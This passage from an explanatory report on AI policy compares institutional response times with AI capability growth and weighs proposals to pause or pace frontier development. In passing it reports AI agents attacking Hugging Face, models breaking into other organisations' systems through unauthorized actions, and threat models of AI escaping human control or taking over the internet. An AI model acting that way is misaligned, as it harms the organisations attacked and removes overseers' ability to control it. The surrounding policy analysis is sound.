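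These figures are all rough, partly because test scores are an imperfect measure of danger. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so a model that matches last spring's best scores may still fail at a long attack. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, which delays ordinary criminals from using them. For both reasons, the real buffer could be longer than the gap in scores.

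The time available to respond could also be much shorter. Thieves might steal a closed model before its release, or users might trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Toner adds that new techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The autumn attacks in Switzerland, which relied on new software, may be an example.

The buffer helps some defenders more than others. With a five-month buffer, a hospital that needs two years to install a defence is exposed for 19 months. Forecasting could close that gap only if someone predicted the danger 19 months before the ability appeared and the hospital acted on the prediction. AISI estimated in February that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, so the forecaster would have to look about four doublings ahead. A software company that can repair its own code in two weeks could start after the ability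 appeared and still finish in time.

Toner does not claim that preparation would be enough. She would not expect society to cope well if several new kinds of attack arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Her argument is about misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience living with machines more capable than humans.

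### Capability doublings during each response

The table compares each response with a capability that doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons. "Not counted" means the count starts after people had noticed the problem, so those totals are too short.

| Response | Noticing | Deciding | Putting into effect | Total | Four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
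| US seat belts, to New York's 1984 law | Not counted | 7 years | 18 years | 25 years | 75 |
| CFCs, to the end of production in rich countries | 11 years | 2.3 years | 8.3 years | 21.5 years | 65 |
| EU AI Act, to the first high-risk duties | Not counted | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 20 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not counted | 9.5 months | 12.5 months | 22 months | 5.5 |
| Australian law after the Medicare break-in | 12 weeks | 2 months | Not before 2027 | At least 6.5 months | At least 1.6 |
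| US Congress after the attack on Hugging Face | 10 days | Undecided on 1 October | – | At least 2.7 months | At least 0.7 |
| Project Glasswing | Not counted | Not counted | 7 months by 2 November, with 12% of reported flaws patched | At least 7 months | At least 1.7 |

After twenty doublings, a model with a one-hour time horizon would have a horizon of about a million hours, or about 500 years of one person's work. It's hard to know what a horizon that long would mean, and the trend may slow long before then. The legal cases also don't set a lower limit on how long a government needs to act, because most people involved did not think they were in a race.

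Danger can also grow more slowly than capability. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 20 hours, and a model's chance of success follows METR's fitted curve. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would succeed about 23% of the time. After four doublings, its horizon would be 80 hours and it would succeed about 77% of the time. The horizon would have grown 16-fold, but the chance of success only about 3.3-fold. If the target had fixed the flaws the attack depends on, the danger might not have grown at all.

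Danger can also grow faster than capability, as when falling costs suddenly make thousands of small companies worth attacking. The last column of the table is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous AI will be when a response is ready. It better measures how outdated the response may be. Europe's legislators faced this problem when ChatGPT appeared halfway through their negotiations.

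### If technology speeds up and decisions do not

Institutions would fall much further behind if AI sped up science and engineering generally. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would face new weapons, new ways to seize power and questions about the rights of digital beings in rapid succession. Many of their decisions would be hard to reverse, and the people making them would still need time to understand each problem, argue about it and agree.

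If a century of progress happened in ten years, 40 years' worth would happen during a four-year term of government, about as much as between the first microprocessors and smartphones. To keep pace as well as it did with CFCs, the world would have to go from the first warning to the end of production in about 26 months instead of 21.5 years. The EU would have to draft, pass and apply its AI Act in eight months.

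Institutions could use AI too, to search for early signs of danger, compare possible laws and help companies comply. But they gain little if AI speeds up only the stages that were already quick. If AI had made noticing instant and halved the time needed for deciding, the response to CFCs would have taken about 9.5 years instead of 21.5. New York's law would still have taken 17 months instead of 22, because more than half of its timetable is the wait between being signed and taking effect.

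Project Glasswing had the same problem. AI made finding flaws much faster, and work piled up for the people who had to check and repair them. Many partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which should help. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers VulnCheck's criticism that this is happening too slowly. A maintainer could go faster by accepting AI-written repairs without reading them, but a bad repair in widely used software can break thousands of other programs.

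Governments would face a similar choice with more at stake. They could keep pace by letting AI systems make more decisions, but Bernardi and colleagues consider this a threat because officials may no longer be able to check those decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that society can't leave every problem to more advanced AI, since some problems will arise before that help exists and some chances to solve them will pass early.

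Another reply is that institutions move much faster in a crisis. In March 2020, many governments closed schools and borders within days of deciding that COVID-19 was out of control, without waiting years for legislation. The Trump administration has already restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns by using export controls, a power it already had for other reasons, as FedScoop notes.

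Emergency powers shorten the deciding stage most. They don't help if nobody has noticed the danger, as with the Medicare portal for most of the summer, and they can't immediately train staff or repair software. People also tend to accept emergency measures only once the harm is obvious, which is too late for a single abrupt catastrophe. Against misuse, an emergency order works best during the adaptation buffer, while a few companies still control the dangerous models. A government can order a company to stop offering a model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

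## Proposals for slowing down or buying time

Emergency orders apply to models that already exist, but developers can also take longer to build the next one. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss "pacing", deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Slower development doesn't always make a catastrophe less likely, because its effect depends on where the danger comes from and how people use the extra time.

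### When delay helps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, while a step risk comes from making a particular change. Someone with a heart condition faces a state risk for as long as it goes untreated. The operation that would cure it carries a step risk. Operating twice as fast wouldn't halve that risk, but the surgeon might reduce it by practising beforehand.

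Delay increases state risk, the risk that accumulates while the world remains in a dangerous state. Suppose the world faces a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until it develops a technology that ends the danger. If that takes 50 years, the total chance is 39%. If faster progress cuts the wait to 25 years, the total is 22%. Now suppose that reaching safety instead takes ten advances, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is then 18%, whether progress is fast or slow.

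Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell use economic models to argue that faster growth can lower total risk. A society that stops at a dangerous level of technology will almost certainly suffer a catastrophe eventually, because even a small yearly risk adds up. Faster growth gets it through the dangerous period sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people tend to give up more consumption for safety. The argument is weaker if speed makes each step more dangerous, for example because nobody has time to study one system before building the next. Supporters of pacing think this is already happening in AI development.

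### A model with an 18-month takeoff

The economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University explored this question in three linked papers in November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one developer's progress from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this takeoff, at full speed, lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Because the 75% is an assumption, the model can show only how delay would change the risk if it were that high.

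In this model, the hazard rate per month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

State hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, while step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard of every later model.

A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 under the cumulative-risk formula. Halving the total hazard lowers the chance to 50%, and halving the hazard again lowers it to 29%. In Gan's scenario, a developer that spends 5% of its compute on safety research needs about eight months to halve later hazard. If it stops capability research and moves that compute to safety research, it needs less than four months.

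A pause achieves much more if it comes early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same takeoff, in which capability takes 15 months to get halfway and three more for the rest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in those last three months. The table applies the paper's equations and values to a one-year pause in capability research, after which development resumes at its old pace. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe in this model is 75%.

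| Start of the pause | Safety research continues as usual | Freed compute also goes to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 40% | 15% |
| Month 6 | 43% | 19% |
| Month 12 | 52% | 31% |
| Month 15 | 67% | 50% |
| Month 17 | 90% | 81% |

A pause in month 17 makes catastrophe more likely because a very dangerous model stays in use for an extra year. Developers could avoid much of that risk by going back to an earlier model, but customers would then lose the newer one.

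### How the assumptions change the answer

Gan set the productivity of safety research using the 40% in the first row, which is another judgement by the AI Futures Project. If safety research is only half as productive, the same pause lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. If the research achieves nothing, the pause raises the risk slightly, because state hazard continues for another year.

Gan also assumes that the hazard comes equally from using the best current model (state hazard) and from training a better one (step hazard). If it all came from training, a pause in month 17 would lower the risk to 62% instead of raising it to 90%. The decision to pause late therefore depends heavily on which kind of hazard is greater.

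The overall level of danger changes the size of the effect more than its direction. Gan treats a 75% risk as the top of a range and also considers 25%. Starting from 25%, halving the hazard lowers the risk to 13%, a much smaller absolute benefit than halving it at 75%.

The model may be too optimistic about early pauses, because it assumes that safety knowledge gained from weak AI systems still protects people from much stronger ones. That knowledge would not protect them in Soares's "sharp left turn". Researchers may also learn very little from early systems. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because AI systems then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. If he is right, the best time to pause is after systems become good enough to study but before hazard rises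 steeply. To pause then, a government would have to recognise that period while it was happening.

Regulators could instead limit the hazard and let the length of the delay vary. One option from the AI Futures Project is to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. But a government that fears foreign rivals may also want to limit the delay. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard without safety knowledge would be about 57 times the allowed level. Developers would need at least 17 months to reduce it enough, even if they devoted all their compute to safety research. They have 30 months in total, so they can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity in these units.

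A developer could try to meet both limits by doing only safety research first and then carrying out the development it had postponed. In the scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan calculates that a version of this plan would lower the risk to 8% even if safety research were close to the minimum productivity required. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of it would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%.

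### The company pauses of 2026

Companies have announced much shorter pauses. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced tools to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically.

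Anthropic paused some training over the summer after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Criteria like these are more useful than a fixed end date because staff can't just wait for the pause to end.

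Anthropic then postponed pretraining for its next model, this time without an accident prompting the delay. It moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that this let the company move more staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

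If a developer stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of Gan's takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%, or to 66% if the freed compute also went to safety. Anthropic's delay covers less, since smaller research projects continue. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The security repairs may still reduce the risk by far more than these amounts, because a thief who stole the model could make any later pause irrelevant.

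### From a year or two to fourteen days

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety work.

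The essay proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists Amodei's priorities for the extra time as better monitoring and containment, research on alignment and on what happens inside models, and more testing.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government-approved testers would examine the model, and independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Authorities could block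 training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities.

The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a large gain in capability, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, though staff may still use the new model for safety and security research during that time.

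Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait for the new one, so how much the wait slows progress depends on how much more useful the new model is to them. If the new model makes research m times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets research back by w × (1 − 1/m) days of progress at the new speed.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
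|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period has little downside if AI improves gradually. The downside is much larger if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, but that is also when a delay would be most valuable.

The length of each wait still matters. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate and considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. A company could reduce the total by training three larger generations instead of six smaller ones, though each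 step might then be more dangerous. A law would also need to stop companies from dividing one large gain into several that each fell below the threshold.

Amodei's principles are not yet a bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may try to pass AI legislation, but could face resistance from the White House. Even if Congress moved as fast as New York did with its RAISE Act, a bill introduced that month would not take effect until about November 2028.

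### Triggers agreed in advance

Developers or governments can also decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set capability levels with matching safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, mainly on the grounds that the total danger depends on what every developer does and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

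A trigger for stopping AI development has little effect while the danger remains low, so it can be acceptable both to sceptics who expect never to reach the threshold and to worried people who expect it to stop development in time. But the company that set the trigger can change it when stopping becomes expensive, as Anthropic did. A law or contract would be harder to change.

Triggers also need good measurements, as Anthropic's changing view of its own threshold for faster AI research shows. Infrequent tests make the problem worse. If a company tests its models every three months and capability doubles every four, models can reach up to 1.7 times the threshold before anyone notices. If capability doubles every month, they can reach up to eight times the threshold.

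The threshold for a pause must come early enough for the pause to help. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, made public in October, that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. The bill would let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. By the time that risk was imminent, a model might already be in the position of Gan's month 17. The principles Amodei published six weeks later would let authorities act before training.

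### Resilience as an alternative to delay

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at absorbing and recovering from harm than slow AI down. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that policymakers can't give reliable probabilities for AI catastrophes, and should prefer measures that help in many possible futures. For example, working backups make a hospital safer whether AI agents, ordinary criminals or a faulty update take down its systems. They also worry that restrictions on who may build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies, creating single points of failure.

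A waiting period could add to this concentration. As Tech Trenches points out, a company that has just sold billions of dollars in shares can afford testers, evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a smaller rival can. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small developers but not those trying to catch up.

Resilience takes time to build, however, so the need for it is partly a reason to want a slower pace. It also works best against harms that leave most of society functioning, and offers little protection if an AI system gains lasting control over the institutions that would have to recover.

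RAND recommends that the United States keep several options open. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 473* that RAND would favour buying time, building defences and investing in resilience if serious danger is close. If serious danger isn't close, or if people would be in greater danger without advanced AI, the case for faster development is stronger.

### Whether anyone can check a pause

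Outsiders cannot verify most of Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, will see training begin, or can tell which tasks use a new model during the 14-day wait. The company also decides what counts as safety research. Anthropic had already mentioned a pause of "more than a month" in the October prospectus for its share sale, so the delay was not entirely new.

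A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved the date. Independent evaluators could check future waits by inspecting records of which computing jobs used the new model. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators have not received all the access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports will achieve much unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei argues for a law because he accepts that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

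### Rivals who keep going

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero and said that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, set to maximise their joint gains, would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September would not slow the race in this model, because it requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

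Foreign rivals are harder to bind to a slowdown. In Gan's example, a second country is six months behind the leader and initially gets about 80% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. A leader in that position could pause alone for a short time without being caught, but not indefinitely. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

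Slowing down in one country can raise the risk for the world. Gan finds that a risk ceiling can have this effect, as can a rule that makes developers use older models for AI research. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, when a rival can catch up and have a very dangerous system too. Amodei's proposed wait is a mild form of the second rule, so it could have the same drawback if it applied only in the United States. Rules that limit research compute throughout takeoff spread the delay more evenly.

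thezvi thinks America's lead is large enough for it to manage the risk from China. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still oppose it, his main objection is not really about rivals.

### Compute that builds up during a pause

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause, so development may be much faster when it resumes than when it stopped. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples during a one-year pause, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research. If developers paused for a year at the start of takeoff and then put half of their compute into research as before, takeoff would last about 11 months after the pause instead of 18. The pause would delay the end of takeoff by only five months.

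Regulators could prevent AI development from speeding up after a pause by continuing to limit research compute. Even if development did speed up, the safety knowledge gained during the pause would remain useful.

Growing compute is a bigger problem for an international agreement, because a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years. As that time shrinks, the leader needs closer monitoring to catch cheating in time, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Verified safety research by both countries extends the limit to 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. The AI Futures Project has proposed a longer pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures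 depend on assumed national interests and costs, but they suggest that a long pause would have to limit compute growth or make inspection much cheaper.

### Whether pacing matters in an explosion

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that a slower pace would help if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the speed of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but developers would still reach the threshold, and he thinks alignment research would then fall behind immediately. In his view, only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could organise one.

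Smith is right that delay by itself does not remove the threshold. But his conclusion also assumes that what researchers learn before the explosion stops being useful once the explosion begins. In Gan's model, that knowledge stays useful, and an extra year of safety research before takeoff lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The truth could be anywhere between these two assumptions. To help find out where, researchers could, for example, develop a safety method on an older AI model and measure how well it works on each newer one.

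Unlike a general slowdown, a compulsory wait before each new AI model could help build its successor would act directly on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If the wait were 90 days, at most about four generations a year could begin that work, however capable they were, and people would have some time to examine each one. But the rule would have to cover every developer able to start the loop, and companies would need enough control over their own systems to keep a new model out of AI research during the wait.

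Other critics think the danger calls for stopping altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban avoids having to choose the right speed, but it faces the same difficulties with verification and foreign rivals, and it would give up the technology's benefits indefinitely.

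### Choosing a measure without knowing the curve

| Measure | Most useful when | If AI improves more slowly than expected | If AI improves faster than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause for repairs | Staff know which faults to fix | The company loses some weeks of progress | New faults appear before staff have fixed the old ones |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Each model greatly speeds up work on the next | Little progress is lost | People may still not understand a model when the wait ends |
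| Advance trigger | Tests measure the danger well | It costs little beyond the testing | Models pass the threshold between tests |
| Long pause by all leading developers | Hazard is about to rise steeply | People lose years of benefits, and the agreement may fail before they need it | The pause may start too late and leave dangerous models in use |
| Resilience | Harms are limited and society can recover | Defences still protect against ordinary crime and accidents | Defences are unfinished when the danger arrives |

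Governments can start on triggers and resilience without first settling how fast AI will improve. A long pause is much harder to justify under uncertainty, because it is most effective if it begins before the danger is obvious, but its drawbacks are greatest if the danger is distant. If there is a 10% chance of a takeoff like Gan's and no danger otherwise, a one-year pause at the start would lower the overall risk of catastrophe from 7.5% to 4%. People who accept both estimates could still disagree about whether that reduction is worth a year's delay in new medicines.
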